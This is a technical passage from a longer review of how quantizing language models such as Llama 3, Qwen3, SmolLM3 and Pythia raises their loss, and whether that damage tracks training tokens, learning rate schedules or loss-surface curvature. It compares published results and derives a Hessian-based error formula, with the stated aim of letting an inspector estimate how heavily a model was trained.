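Meta trained Llama 3 8B and 70B on the same number of tokens, which gives the smaller model about 1,900 tokens per parameter and the larger one about 210. Both scaling laws predict that the larger model should lose less, roughly half as much as the smaller one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the 70B model was indeed notably robust. On benchmark accuracy it was. With AWQ at 3 bits, its average over five commonsense tests fell by 2.1 points, against 4.2 for the 8B model. The rise in loss gives a less consistent picture:

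| Test text (3 bits, groups of 128) | 8B, GPTQ | 70B, GPTQ | 8B, AWQ | 70B, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia) | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C4 (web pages) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper articles) | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The 70B model lost about half as much as the 8B model on newspaper articles, as predicted, but nearly twice as much on Wikipedia. Llama 3 70B may have lost more there because it had memorized more of Wikipedia, but Huang and colleagues did not investigate why. An inspector who measured only on Wikipedia would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one who used newspaper articles.

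The 70B model also loses far more accuracy than the other Llama models when its values are rounded to 8 bits with one scale per row. Qin rounded a range of open models this way and tested them on eight reasoning benchmarks. Most lost less than 1 percent of their accuracy, including Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 70B and Qwen2-72B, but Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell to 45.4 percent. The damage appeared even when Qin rounded only the weights and left the activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers, at 16 bits.

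The cause was a set of very large weights in the first few blocks of the network. In one matrix of the first block, the largest weight is 93 in Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.05 in Llama 3 8B and 0.07 in Llama 2 70B. At 8 bits, the step size is the largest weight divided by 127, so a row containing a 93 has steps of 0.73, and every weight smaller than 0.37 in magnitude rounds to zero. If the other weights in the row are about as small as those in the 8B model, they all become zero. The outliers occur at the same few input positions in many rows, so they damage a large part of the matrix.

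Qin confirmed this explanation by fixing the problem. Only 15 of the model's 560 weight matrices (2.68 percent) needed finer scales. Giving each group of 1,024 weights its own scale in only these matrices raised accuracy to 73.4 percent, about the same as the original model's. Rescaling the weights and their inputs so that neither contained such extreme values also worked.

The token count cannot explain this weakness in the 70B model. Llama 3 8B was trained on about nine times as many tokens per parameter but does not have the problem. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on slightly more tokens in total, has no weight above 1 in its worst matrix. Qin could not find the origin of the outliers, since the models that share the 70B's architecture or its training methods do not have them. Anyone who relied on 8-bit rounding with one scale per row would wrongly conclude that the 70B model was by far the most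 heavily trained of the three.

### Careful quantization of Llama 3.1

In *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?* (2025), Kurtić, Marques and colleagues quantized the chat versions of all three Llama 3.1 models and ran more than 500,000 evaluations. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits worked well for the 8B and 405B models but caused noticeable losses at 70B, the same exception Qin found. They reduced the losses with SmoothQuant, which rescales weights and activations before rounding. For 4-bit weights they used GPTQ with groups of 128 weights, and chose each group's range to minimize the rounding error instead of setting it by the largest weight.

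| Llama 3.1 model | Tokens per parameter | Older benchmarks: original / 8-bit / 4-bit | Harder benchmarks: original / 8-bit / 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,900 | 74.1 / 74.3 / 73.1 | 27.6 / 28.0 / 26.5 |
| 70B | 210 | 84.4 / 84.3 / 84.0 | 41.7 / 40.5 / 40.6 |
| 405B | 39 | 86.8 / 86.2 / 86.8 | 48.7 / 47.9 / 48.2 |

The largest drop is 1.2 points, for the 8-bit 70B model on the harder benchmarks. At 4 bits, the drops in accuracy shrink as the models grow, as the scaling laws would predict for models trained on about the same number of tokens. But the 8-bit version of the 8B model scored higher than the original on both sets of benchmarks, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise. With careful quantization at these widths, benchmark accuracy contains too little signal to estimate anything about training. An inspector would need to measure the model's loss directly,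 at lower bit widths.

These results are consistent with the finding that Llama 3 8B degraded more than Llama 2 7B, since Kurtić and colleagues did not test Llama 2 and a model's loss can rise by several hundredths of a nat with little change in benchmark scores. They do show that degradation depends heavily on the settings chosen for quantization. Lee and colleagues reported a 10-point drop for the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B on the harder benchmarks, which Kurtić and colleagues reduced to 0.7 points with better settings.

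### Qwen3 and 36 trillion tokens

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3. For models of the same size, the scaling laws predict that this would cause about 1.6 times as much degradation. Zheng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Llama 3 study, quantized Qwen3 and reported that it was more fragile than Llama 3 at 3 bits or fewer. In their example, 3-bit AWQ raised perplexity on C4 from 9.2 to 11.6 for Llama 3 8B and from 10.4 to 23.8 for Qwen3 8B. Measured in nats, the increase in loss was 3.6 times as large for Qwen3.

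Their own tables do not support the general claim when compared with those of the earlier study. The figures below are increases in WikiText2 loss, in nats, for the two models before chat training.

| Quantizer | Bits | Scale shared by | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 3 | group of 128 | 0.30 | 1.17 |
| AWQ | 3 | whole row | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| AWQ | 4 | group of 128 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
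| AWQ | 4 | whole row | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPTQ | 4 | group of 128 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPTQ | 4 | whole row | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| GPTQ | 2 | group of 128 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Round-to-nearest | 4 | whole row | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Qwen3 lost more only with AWQ and groups of 128. Those results are odd because smaller groups should make rounding more accurate. They did for Llama 3, but for Qwen3 they more than doubled the loss at 3 bits. The cause may be how AWQ ran with these settings rather than the model. The two studies also used different sample texts for quantization, WikiText2 for Llama 3 and C4 for Qwen3. This should favor Llama 3 on a WikiText2 test, yet Qwen3 still lost less with GPTQ.

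Both models also lost less than Ouyang and colleagues' estimate implies. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4.5 trillion tokens would lose 0.2 nats at 4 bits. Qwen3 8B, trained on eight times as many tokens, lost between 0.02 and 0.09 nats with GPTQ, depending on the test text and the grouping. Llama 3 8B lost between 0.06 and 0.25 nats.

Comparing Qwen3 models with one another is more informative, since they share a tokenizer and much of a recipe. If all of them saw the full 36 trillion tokens, the smallest has 60,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond anything in the scaling-law studies. These are rises in loss on C4:

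| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Round-to-nearest, 4 bits, whole row | GPTQ, 4 bits, group of 128 | AWQ, 3 bits, whole row | AWQ, 3 bits, group of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 60,000 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 1.07 | 1.65 |
| 1.7 billion | 21,000 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| 4 billion | 9,000 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 8 billion | 4,500 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 14 billion | 2,600 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

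With GPTQ, and with AWQ on whole rows, larger models generally lost less, as the scaling laws predict. But with round-to-nearest, the 14-billion-parameter model lost three times as much as the 4-billion-parameter model, and the 32-billion-parameter chat model lost even more, at 1.18 nats. Outlier weights could explain this, as they did in Llama 3 70B, but Zheng and colleagues did not examine the weights.

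### What comparisons between families can establish

A later measurement gives further reason for caution. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which only 16 weights share a scale. Its loss on C4 rose by 0.019 nats, about one-sixtieth of the rise that Zheng and colleagues measured. Both groups rounded each weight to the nearest available 4-bit value, so the difference came from the number format and the sharing of scales.

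Published comparisons often mix such settings. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B kept nearly all their accuracy at 8 bits, while GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost up to 57.4 percent. But the GPT-OSS version used a different file format and quantizer, and possibly only English sample text. These differences, which the paper treats as a confound, could explain the larger loss, so the result is not good evidence about the effects of training.

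Using one quantizer for every model would remove that problem, but the models' training recipes would still differ. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared very small models from OLMo, a family of research models with open training data, and found that those trained with a weight decay of 0.01 consistently degraded more under quantization. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training. Developers of commercial models choose it and dozens of other settings separately for each generation.

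*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of heavily quantized small models, compared sizes within each of six families and found that the larger model degraded less in five of them. This design controls for the tokenizer and the evaluation, but it provides little evidence about the effect of training tokens. Developers often train every size on the same number of tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3, or do not disclose the number for each size. When the number is the same, a family with five sizes provides five observations about model size but only one about token count. Comparing Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 provides three token counts, but these families also differ in vocabulary, data and training recipe, which could account for the results.

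Comparisons like these can still expose errors in a proposed method. Llama 3 8B and 70B were trained on the same number of tokens, but when they were quantized with GPTQ and tested on Wikipedia text, the ratio of the 70B model's degradation to the 8B model's was three to four times what the scaling laws predict. Degradation grows roughly with the square root of the token count, so an inspector who used the laws to compare the two models' token counts would get the ratio wrong by a factor of 10 or more. To find out whether training on more tokens causes more degradation, researchers have to hold the recipe fixed and change only the length of training.

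## Is the token count or the learning rate responsible?

Later checkpoints in a training run have been trained on more tokens, but the learning rate is usually lower by then too. If lowering the rate makes a model more sensitive to rounding, degradation will rise with the token count even if the tokens themselves have no effect. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that this confound accounts for most of the trend in the two 2024 studies. Their experiments are good evidence that the learning rate matters, but weaker evidence that the token count doesn't.

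Token count and learning rate are confounded in a different way in each study. Ouyang and colleagues measured unfinished checkpoints of Pythia, whose cosine schedule lowers the learning rate after warmup. By their last checkpoint, at 206 billion of 300 billion tokens, the rate had fallen to about 31 percent of its peak. Token count and learning rate changed together throughout, so their effects cannot be separated using this data.

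Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each token count and quantized it at the end of its cosine schedule, which avoids the problem of unfinished decay. Their peak learning rate depended on model size but not on token count. However, the models trained on more tokens also trained for more steps at low rates. If the schedule ends at zero, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for the last fifth of the run, which is about 2.5 billion tokens in a 12-billion-token run and 20 billion in a 100-billion-token run.

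### SmolLM3 and OLMo 2

A warmup-stable-decay schedule makes it easier to separate the effect of token count from that of the learning rate, because the rate stays constant while the tokens accumulate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, covering models with up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. Their clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on about 11 trillion tokens. Its learning rate stayed at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for roughly the first 10 trillion tokens and then decayed.

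Under 4-bit GPTQ, SmolLM3's degradation rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed nearly flat for the rest of the constant-learning-rate phase. It rose sharply during the learning-rate decay, by far more than at any earlier point. A square-root law instead predicts a threefold rise between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens. At 3 bits, the drop in average accuracy on 12 benchmarks followed the same pattern as the loss, with more noise.

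The four OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, were trained with a learning rate that decayed slowly on a cosine schedule over 4 to 6 trillion tokens, then linearly and steeply over a short second phase. Their degradation from 3-bit quantization rose gradually in the first phase and sharply in the second. The timing fits the learning-rate explanation, but the developers also switched to high-quality data for the second phase, which may have contributed. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues themselves caution that the learning rate may not directly cause the degradation.

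OpenSci, a set of 1.3-billion-parameter research models, showed the same surge during learning-rate decay at very different token counts. Degradation also increased as the learning rate fell in two other models, Amber and Apertus, but less predictably. Amber's 4-bit degradation jumped after a brief spike in the unquantized model's validation loss, for reasons Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could not identify. Apertus had large, erratic degradation from the beginning, possibly because of numerical problems.

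An inspector would normally receive a finished model, and these trajectories are weak evidence of how finished models with different token counts compare. Long training at a constant learning rate might make a model more fragile in a way that appears only once the rate is lowered. If so, SmolLM3 would have ended with much less degradation if its developers had started the decay after 1 trillion tokens. Testing this requires several finished models from the same run.

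### One model decayed at several token counts

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues ran this test on a small scale. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with a constant learning rate of 0.003 after the warmup. They started separate learning-rate decays to zero from that run at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. The finished models shared the same recipe and peak learning rate but were trained on different amounts of text, from about 75 to 625 tokens per parameter.

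All the models ended with comparable 4-bit degradation. Kumar and colleagues' law predicts a 2.9-fold increase between 12 and 100 billion tokens, and Ouyang and colleagues' fit to 4-bit GPTQ results predicts a fourfold increase. Degradation rose slightly while the learning rate was constant, but much less than during each decay. The pattern was similar with AWQ and bitsandbytes. This comparison is the most direct evidence against the scaling laws, since it uses finished models and covers much of the range of tokens per parameter in which Kumar and colleagues found that degradation grew.

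The two groups measure degradation differently, but that cannot explain their disagreement. Kumar and colleagues use the absolute rise in loss. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues divide the rise by the original loss, arguing that the same absolute rise matters more when the original loss is low, because reducing a low loss further takes much more compute. More training lowers the original loss, so the relative measure grows slightly faster with token count than the absolute one. If the absolute degradation had tripled, the relative measure would have more than tripled. The choice of measure matters more when comparing models of different sizes. A rise of 0.05 nats is 1.6 percent of a small model's loss of 3.1, but 2.5 percent of a larger model's loss of 2.0.

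The strength of the result depends on how long the decays lasted, which the paper reports inconsistently. It gives the length both as 1,900 steps and as 10 percent of the run, but 10 percent of the full 190,000-step run is 19,000 steps. If every decay lasted 1,900 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, all the models had the same amount of training at a low learning rate, and the result would mean only that extra tokens at a high rate do little harm. If each decay lasted 10 percent of its run, low-rate training grew with the token count and degradation still didn't rise, which would be a more serious problem for the scaling laws.

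### Cosine decay and warmup-stable-decay

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with two learning rate schedules. Degradation grew with the token count under cosine decay, but under warmup-stable-decay it grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and not at all at 160 million. The models trained with warmup-stable-decay could also reach a lower loss before quantization. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also compared the schedules at 160 million parameters using the same learning rate for both, and degradation again depended more on the token count under cosine decay than under warmup-stable-decay.

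So the two groups agree about cosine schedules, and the 2024 result was not a measurement error. The growth at 70 million parameters shows that a constant learning rate doesn't always remove the effect. The abstract of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' paper describes degradation after decay as "largely independent of training data scale", a stronger claim than these results support.

Kumar and colleagues had considered the schedule as a possible cause. They retrained their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, using a linear decay after the warmup, and degradation still grew with tokens per parameter. But a linear decay over the whole run is more like a cosine schedule than like warmup-stable-decay:

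| Schedule, ending at zero | Share of the run below a tenth of the peak rate | In a run of 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 20% | 20 billion |
| Linear decay over the whole run | 10% | 10 billion |
| Constant, then linear decay over the last 10% | 1% | 1 billion |

Neither schedule that Kumar and colleagues tried has a long constant phase, so their check could not have shown whether the tokens or the low learning rate caused the growth.

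These results would be consistent with each other if training at a low learning rate causes most of the degradation. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that 3-bit performance worsened sharply near the end of cosine runs, where the rate becomes very small. But in one of their comparisons, a cosine run with a much higher peak rate finished with less degradation and a lower loss than warmup-stable-decay runs. The peak rate can therefore matter more than the shape of the schedule.

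### Peak learning rate and weight decay

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained the 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens at peak learning rates of 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. Models trained with higher peaks degraded less. All four had the same size and token count and finished at a learning rate of zero, so any formula that uses only N, D and bit width predicts the same degradation for all of them. An inspector using such a formula would mistake the effect of the learning rate for a difference in token count.

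In the same experiment, the runs at 0.001 and 0.003 reached a similar loss before quantization, but the one at 0.003 did better at 3 and 4 bits. The quality of the original model can't account for that gap. This helps to rule out the explanation that decay matters only because it lowers a model's loss and rounding may harm better models more.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher learning rates also reduced degradation in a much larger model, OLMo 2 7B. They took versions trained on 250 billion tokens at four learning rates and decayed each rate over another 50 billion tokens. Degradation was smaller overall than in the 160-million-parameter model. These models were trained on only about 43 tokens per parameter, so the test shows that the peak rate also affects degradation in larger models, but not how strong the effect is in heavily overtrained ones.

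Weight decay had a smaller effect. Common implementations of the AdamW optimizer multiply the weight decay by the learning rate, so changing the learning rate also changes the strength of the decay. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used an implementation that separates the two, kept the peak learning rate at 0.003, and varied only the weight decay. Among models with comparable loss, those trained with stronger weight decay degraded less at both 3 and 4 bits.

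This agrees with an earlier paper, *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, in which Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) found that weight decay can limit unusually large activations and make models easier to quantize. They also warned that some published findings about quantization might result from too little weight decay. Kumar and colleagues therefore set weight decay to 0.1. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used the same value in their main experiments, so weak weight decay is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies.

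### Longer training at tuned learning rates

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters at much higher ratios, between 100 and 3,200 tokens per parameter. Each run completed its own learning-rate schedule. Under 4-bit quantization, degradation increased with the token count and became much worse at the highest counts.

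Most of these runs used cosine decay, for which the earlier studies would predict growing degradation. But Watts and colleagues also trained 60-million-parameter models with warmup-stable-decay, lowering the learning rate over the last 10 percent of the run. These models were also most sensitive to quantization at the highest token counts. This is the strongest evidence that the flat result at 160 million parameters does not hold everywhere. It may not hold beyond about 600 tokens per parameter, or in smaller models.

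The peak rate is a confounder here, however. Watts and colleagues tuned it to give the lowest loss before quantization, and the best value fell as training got longer. They used the same values for both schedules. For the 60-million-parameter models they were:

| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 200 | 0.001 |
| 24 billion | 400 | 0.001 |
| 48 billion | 800 | 0.0006 |
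| 96 billion | 1,600 | 0.0006 |
| 192 billion | 3,200 | 0.0003 |

Watts and colleagues found that a lower peak learning rate makes degradation worse. At 192 billion tokens, raising the rate tenfold, to 0.003, made the model more robust to 4-bit rounding, even though it raised the loss before quantization. Part of the growth in degradation between 12 and 192 billion tokens must therefore come from the falling peak. The models trained on 12 and 24 billion tokens shared a rate, as did those trained on 48 and 96 billion, so comparing the models within each pair would isolate the effect of tokens, but the paper does not do this.

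The length of the learning-rate decay also mattered. At 192 billion tokens, decaying over the last 20 percent of the run gave the lowest loss at full precision, but decaying over the last 10 percent gave a lower loss after 4-bit quantization, as one would expect if training at low learning rates causes much of the damage. Replacing AdamW with an optimizer designed to make the model less sensitive to small weight changes also helped, reducing degradation from 0.14 to 0.08 nats at 24 billion tokens and the same peak learning rate.

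Even if the learning rate causes most of the degradation, an inspector might be able to use degradation to estimate the token count. Developers who tune the learning rate will tend to choose lower rates for longer runs, so models trained on more tokens may still degrade more when quantized. But the estimate would then depend on developers following this practice. A developer who kept the rate high, or shortened the decay, could train on far more tokens than an inspector would estimate from the degradation.

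### Pythia-160M, checkpoint by checkpoint

Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, quantized all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M to 4 bits, rounding each weight to the nearest value in groups of 128 weights. He then measured perplexity on held-out text from the training corpus. The table shows the percentage rises in perplexity he reports, converted to nats.

| Training step | Tokens (billions) | Learning rate, % of peak | Perplexity before quantization | Rise in loss at 4 bits (nats) |
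|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21 | 99 | 40.1 | 0.07 |
| 30,000 | 63 | 91 | 35.7 | 0.09 |
| 70,000 | 147 | 57 | 33.7 | 0.11 |
| 77,000 | 161 | 50 | 33.4 | 0.12 |
| 83,000 | 174 | 44 | 34.4 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 210 | 29 | 34.0 | 0.39 |
| 120,000 | 252 | 16 | 34.9 | 0.95 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 10 | 35.3 | 1.82 |

A square-root law fits neither half of this run. Between steps 10,000 and 70,000, the token count grew 7-fold, so the law predicts a 2.7-fold increase in degradation, but the increase was only 1.6-fold. Over the remaining steps, the token count doubled and degradation grew 17-fold, while the law predicts 1.4-fold. Quantizing to 8 bits raised perplexity by less than 1 percent throughout the run.

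Armstrong points out that the learning rate was still about 45 percent of its peak when degradation began to rise sharply, and that perplexity before quantization had just stopped improving. He concludes that the trigger is continued training after a model stops improving, rather than learning rate decay. The evidence for this is weak. Under a cosine schedule the learning rate falls throughout the run, so a single run isn't enough to separate its effect from that of a plateau in the loss. Pythia-160M is also unusual, because its loss got slightly worse as the learning rate fell, whereas decay normally lowers the loss.

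In a second experiment, Armstrong resumed training from step 70,000 for 30,000 steps under different learning rate schedules, with three runs for each. Runs that kept the original cosine schedule reached a degradation of 0.12 nats at step 100,000, compared with 0.39 in the original training. Over the same steps, the new runs processed only 0.25 billion tokens, compared with 63 billion in the original, because their batches were 256 times smaller. This suggests that a falling learning rate is not enough by itself to explain the original degradation. But smaller batches also make each update noisier, which could change a model's sensitivity to rounding. The resumed runs also damaged the model, raising its perplexity before quantization to 44, so they are a poor guide to normal training.

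Returning the learning rate to its peak every 10,000 steps made degradation worse, with a final value of 0.15 nats. This is compatible with the finding that higher rates help, because step 100,000 was the end of a restart cycle, when the rate had just come down from its peak, while the cosine runs were still at 29 percent of their peak rate.

A small test in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Don't assume your final checkpoint is the best one to quantize*, suggests how much chance can affect quantization damage. It compared the original Pythia-160M with two retrained versions, one with the training text in a different order and one with different initial weights. All three had the same size, token count and learning-rate schedule, but 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization with one scale per row raised the loss of their final checkpoints by 2.93, 0.88 and 1.49 nats, respectively. With NF4, a less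 damaging 4-bit format, the increases were much closer together, at 0.15, 0.10 and 0.11 nats. The test used only 20 short texts, so the exact values are unreliable, but the results give an inspector another reason to avoid crude quantizers.

### The missing comparison

The main experiments differ in what they hold fixed:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changes | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, Pythia checkpoints | Model and recipe | Tokens and current learning rate | Rises with tokens |
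| Kumar and colleagues, finished cosine runs | Peak rate at each model size, schedule shape | Tokens and time at low rates | Rises with tokens |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, SmolLM3 before decay | Model and learning rate | Tokens, up to about 3,300 per parameter | Nearly flat |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, 160M model after decay | Peak and final learning rate | Tokens, up to about 625 per parameter | Nearly flat |
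| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, 160M model at four peaks | Tokens and final learning rate | Peak rate | Falls as the peak rises |
| Watts and colleagues, finished 60M models | Model and schedule shape | Tokens, up to 3,200 per parameter, and peak rate | Rises with tokens |

None of these comparisons keeps both the peak learning rate and the decay the same across finished models with thousands of tokens per parameter. An inspector would care about that range because Llama 3 8B has about 1,900 tokens per parameter and the smallest Qwen3 model may have 60,000. SmolLM3 reached that range only while its learning rate was still high. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' finished models had at most 625 tokens per parameter, and Watts and colleagues lowered the peak rate as they increased the token count.

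Researchers could run the experiment by taking SmolLM3 checkpoints from the constant phase, at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and decaying the learning rate of each over a further 10 percent of its token count. With the existing model, that would give three finished versions at about 370, 1,100 and 3,700 tokens per parameter. The two new decays would process 400 billion tokens, or 7.2 × 10²¹ operations by the 6ND estimate, which is less than 4 percent of the compute for the original run. Using the same data mixture in all three decays would keep differences in data from affecting the result. If token count has the effect that the 2024 laws predict, the most heavily trained version should degrade about three times as much as the least trained one.

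## Why does training change a model's sensitivity to rounding?

Studying how rounding damages a model is another way to separate the effect of tokens from that of the learning rate, because the token count itself is the cause in only some explanations of the damage. All of these explanations build on the same piece of calculus.

### The loss caused by a small rounding error

Let ε be the list of rounding errors, one for each weight. If the errors are small, the loss changes by about

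gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε.

Here g is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss along each weight, so gᵀε is the sum of each slope times the error in that weight. H is the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. A diagonal entry, Hᵢᵢ, is the curvature along weight i, or how quickly the slope along that weight changes as the weight moves. The other entries describe how moving one weight changes the slope along another.

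The gradient term tends to average out because rounding moves some weights up and others down. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out that if the rounding is unbiased (its average error is zero), only the Hessian term remains on average. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested whether the gradient matters in practice. Its size usually jumps near the end of training, so they trained a 160-million-parameter model with AdamC, an optimizer that reduces the jump. When quantized, the model degraded almost exactly as much as one trained with the usual AdamW.

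To work out the Hessian term, suppose that the errors of different weights are independent. The product of two different errors then averages to zero, which leaves ½Hᵢᵢεᵢ² for each weight. If neighboring stored values are a distance s apart, rounding to the nearest one gives an error between −s/2 and s/2. When every error in that range is equally likely, the average of ε² is the integral of ε² from −s/2 to s/2, divided by s, which comes to s²/12. The expected rise in loss is therefore

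(s²/24) × tr(H),

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. *QuIP* (2023) proves a matching result for the error in a single layer's output. It also shows that choosing randomly between the two neighboring values, instead of taking the nearest, doubles the average error.

The block of four weights from the first section, 0.09, −0.04, 0.02 and −0.07, has a step of 0.03 at 3 bits. Suppose the curvatures along these weights are 100, 40, 20 and 40, and the off-diagonal entries are zero. The trace is 200, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.03²/24 × 200 = 0.0075 nats. The actual errors were zero for the largest weight and 0.01 for the other three, which gives a rise of ½ × 0.01² × (40 + 20 + 40) = 0.005 nats. The prediction is too high because the quantizer derives its scale from the largest weight and so stores that weight exactly. In a group of 128 weights, one exact value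 makes little difference.

### The effect of removing one bit

Removing one bit roughly doubles the step size s, so it should roughly quadruple the degradation. The factor is larger when few bits remain. If a quantizer sets s to the largest weight divided by 2ᴾ⁻¹ − 1, the divisor is 7 at 4 bits and 3 at 3 bits, so going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies s by 7/3 and the predicted degradation by about 5.4. A quantizer that spreads its values between the smallest and largest weights has 15 intervals at 4 bits and 7 at 3 bits, so the predicted degradation grows by a factor of about 4.6. The table compares these predictions with the two fitted laws.

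| Change in bit width | Formula, scale from largest weight | Formula, smallest to largest weight | Kumar and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | × 4.6 | × 4.3 | × 5.4 | × 3.4 |
| 4 to 3 | × 5.4 | × 4.6 | × 5.4 | × 4.9 |
| 3 to 2 | × 9 | × 5.4 | × 5.4 | × 9.3 |
| 8 to 4 | × 330 | × 290 | × 870 | × 45 |

Between 4 and 3 bits, the fitted laws agree well with the formula. From 8 bits to 4, the formula's prediction lies between theirs. Its shape is closer to the exponential form that Kumar and colleagues chose, because each bit has nearly the same proportional effect once there are many levels. However, its factor per bit is smaller than the one they fitted.

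At 2 bits the rounding errors are no longer small. The expansion is exact only if H is the curvature at some unknown point between the trained and the rounded weights. When these are far apart, the curvature at the trained weights is a poor substitute. Llama 3 8B, for example, lost about 12 times as much at 2 bits as at 3 bits with GPTQ, and about 42 times as much with AWQ.

The derivation also assumes that errors are independent and uniform within each rounding interval, and that few weights lie outside the range of stored values, as *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) states. An outlier weight violates the assumption of uniform errors. When the first weight in the block was 0.90 instead of 0.09, the step was 0.30 and the other three weights rounded to zero. With the same curvatures, the formula predicts a rise of 0.75 nats, but the actual rise is 0.13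 nats because a weight that rounds to zero changes only by its own value.

GPTQ violates the independence assumption by design. *LOTION* (2025) shows that, however the errors are correlated, the expected rise on a quadratic loss is ½ tr(HΣ), where H is the Hessian and Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors. GPTQ picks errors whose off-diagonal contributions cancel part of the diagonal ones. Two models with the same Hessian trace can therefore degrade differently under GPTQ if it can cancel more of the rise in one than in the other.

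Floating-point formats need a different version of the formula because their rounding error grows with the size of the weight. *Q-PACE* (2026) therefore scales each curvature by the square of its weight. Training could make a model more fragile in such a format by moving curvature towards the large weights, even if the total curvature stayed the same.

### Larger steps or higher curvature

Under the formula, training can increase degradation by making the rounding steps larger or by raising the curvature. The very large weights in Llama 3 70B make its rounding steps larger. An inspector can detect larger steps directly by calculating the step sizes from the weights in the file.

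Pretraining does not generally make weights harder to round, at least when few of them share a scale. Chen and colleagues rounded six models to NVFP4, both after pretraining and with random initial weights. The rounding error was about 9.5 percent of the size of the weights in every case. Any change in sensitivity is therefore more likely to come from how the network responds to the error.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found more direct evidence for curvature in 160-million-parameter models they trained at four peak learning rates. They plotted the loss on a plane through three points: the final weights, the quantized weights and an earlier checkpoint. Rounding moved the weights less in models trained at lower rates. That alone would have made these models more robust, but their loss rose more because it climbed more steeply around the final weights.

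Fragility depends on s² times the curvature, not on curvature alone. Doubling all the weights in one matrix and halving those in the next leaves the model's outputs the same in parts of the network where the two changes cancel. In the first matrix, the step s doubles and the curvature falls to a quarter, so the product is unchanged. An inspector comparing models from different developers would need this product, which the rise in loss after round-to-nearest roughly measures.

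### Curvature rises as the learning rate falls

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also tracked curvature during the 100-billion-token run from which they had branched their shorter decays. The Hessian H of a model with 160 million parameters has about 26 quadrillion entries, far too many to compute, so they estimated its trace. They drew random vectors z whose entries are 1 or −1 and averaged zᵀHz, whose expected value is the trace. This requires only the product of H with each vector. They also estimated the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Both estimates used 100 held-out passages.

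The trace stayed roughly stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when it decayed, closely following the quantization error. Sharpness, unlike the trace, also rose early in the constant phase, but only in the steepest direction, while the rest of the 25 largest eigenvalues stayed low. During decay, all 25 increased. Rounding errors point in effectively random directions, so their effect depends on the curvature in all directions, not just the steepest. That would explain why degradation changed little during the early rise in sharpness.

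A simple model suggests why a high learning rate keeps curvature low. If the loss along one weight w is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, a gradient step at learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. When λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weight moves away from it. This limit on λ is about 670 at η = 0.003 and about 6,700 at η = 0.0003, so training can settle where the curvature is higher once the rate has fallen. AdamW rescales its updates, which changes the limit, but the limit still rises as the rate falls.

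Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues only hypothesize that decay makes the model more sensitive to rounding by moving it into a sharper region of the loss. They note that researchers understand little about what changes curvature in realistic training runs. Their measurements show that trace and degradation rise together in one small model, and that both are lower after training at higher peak rates, but not that the trace accounts for the full rise in degradation.

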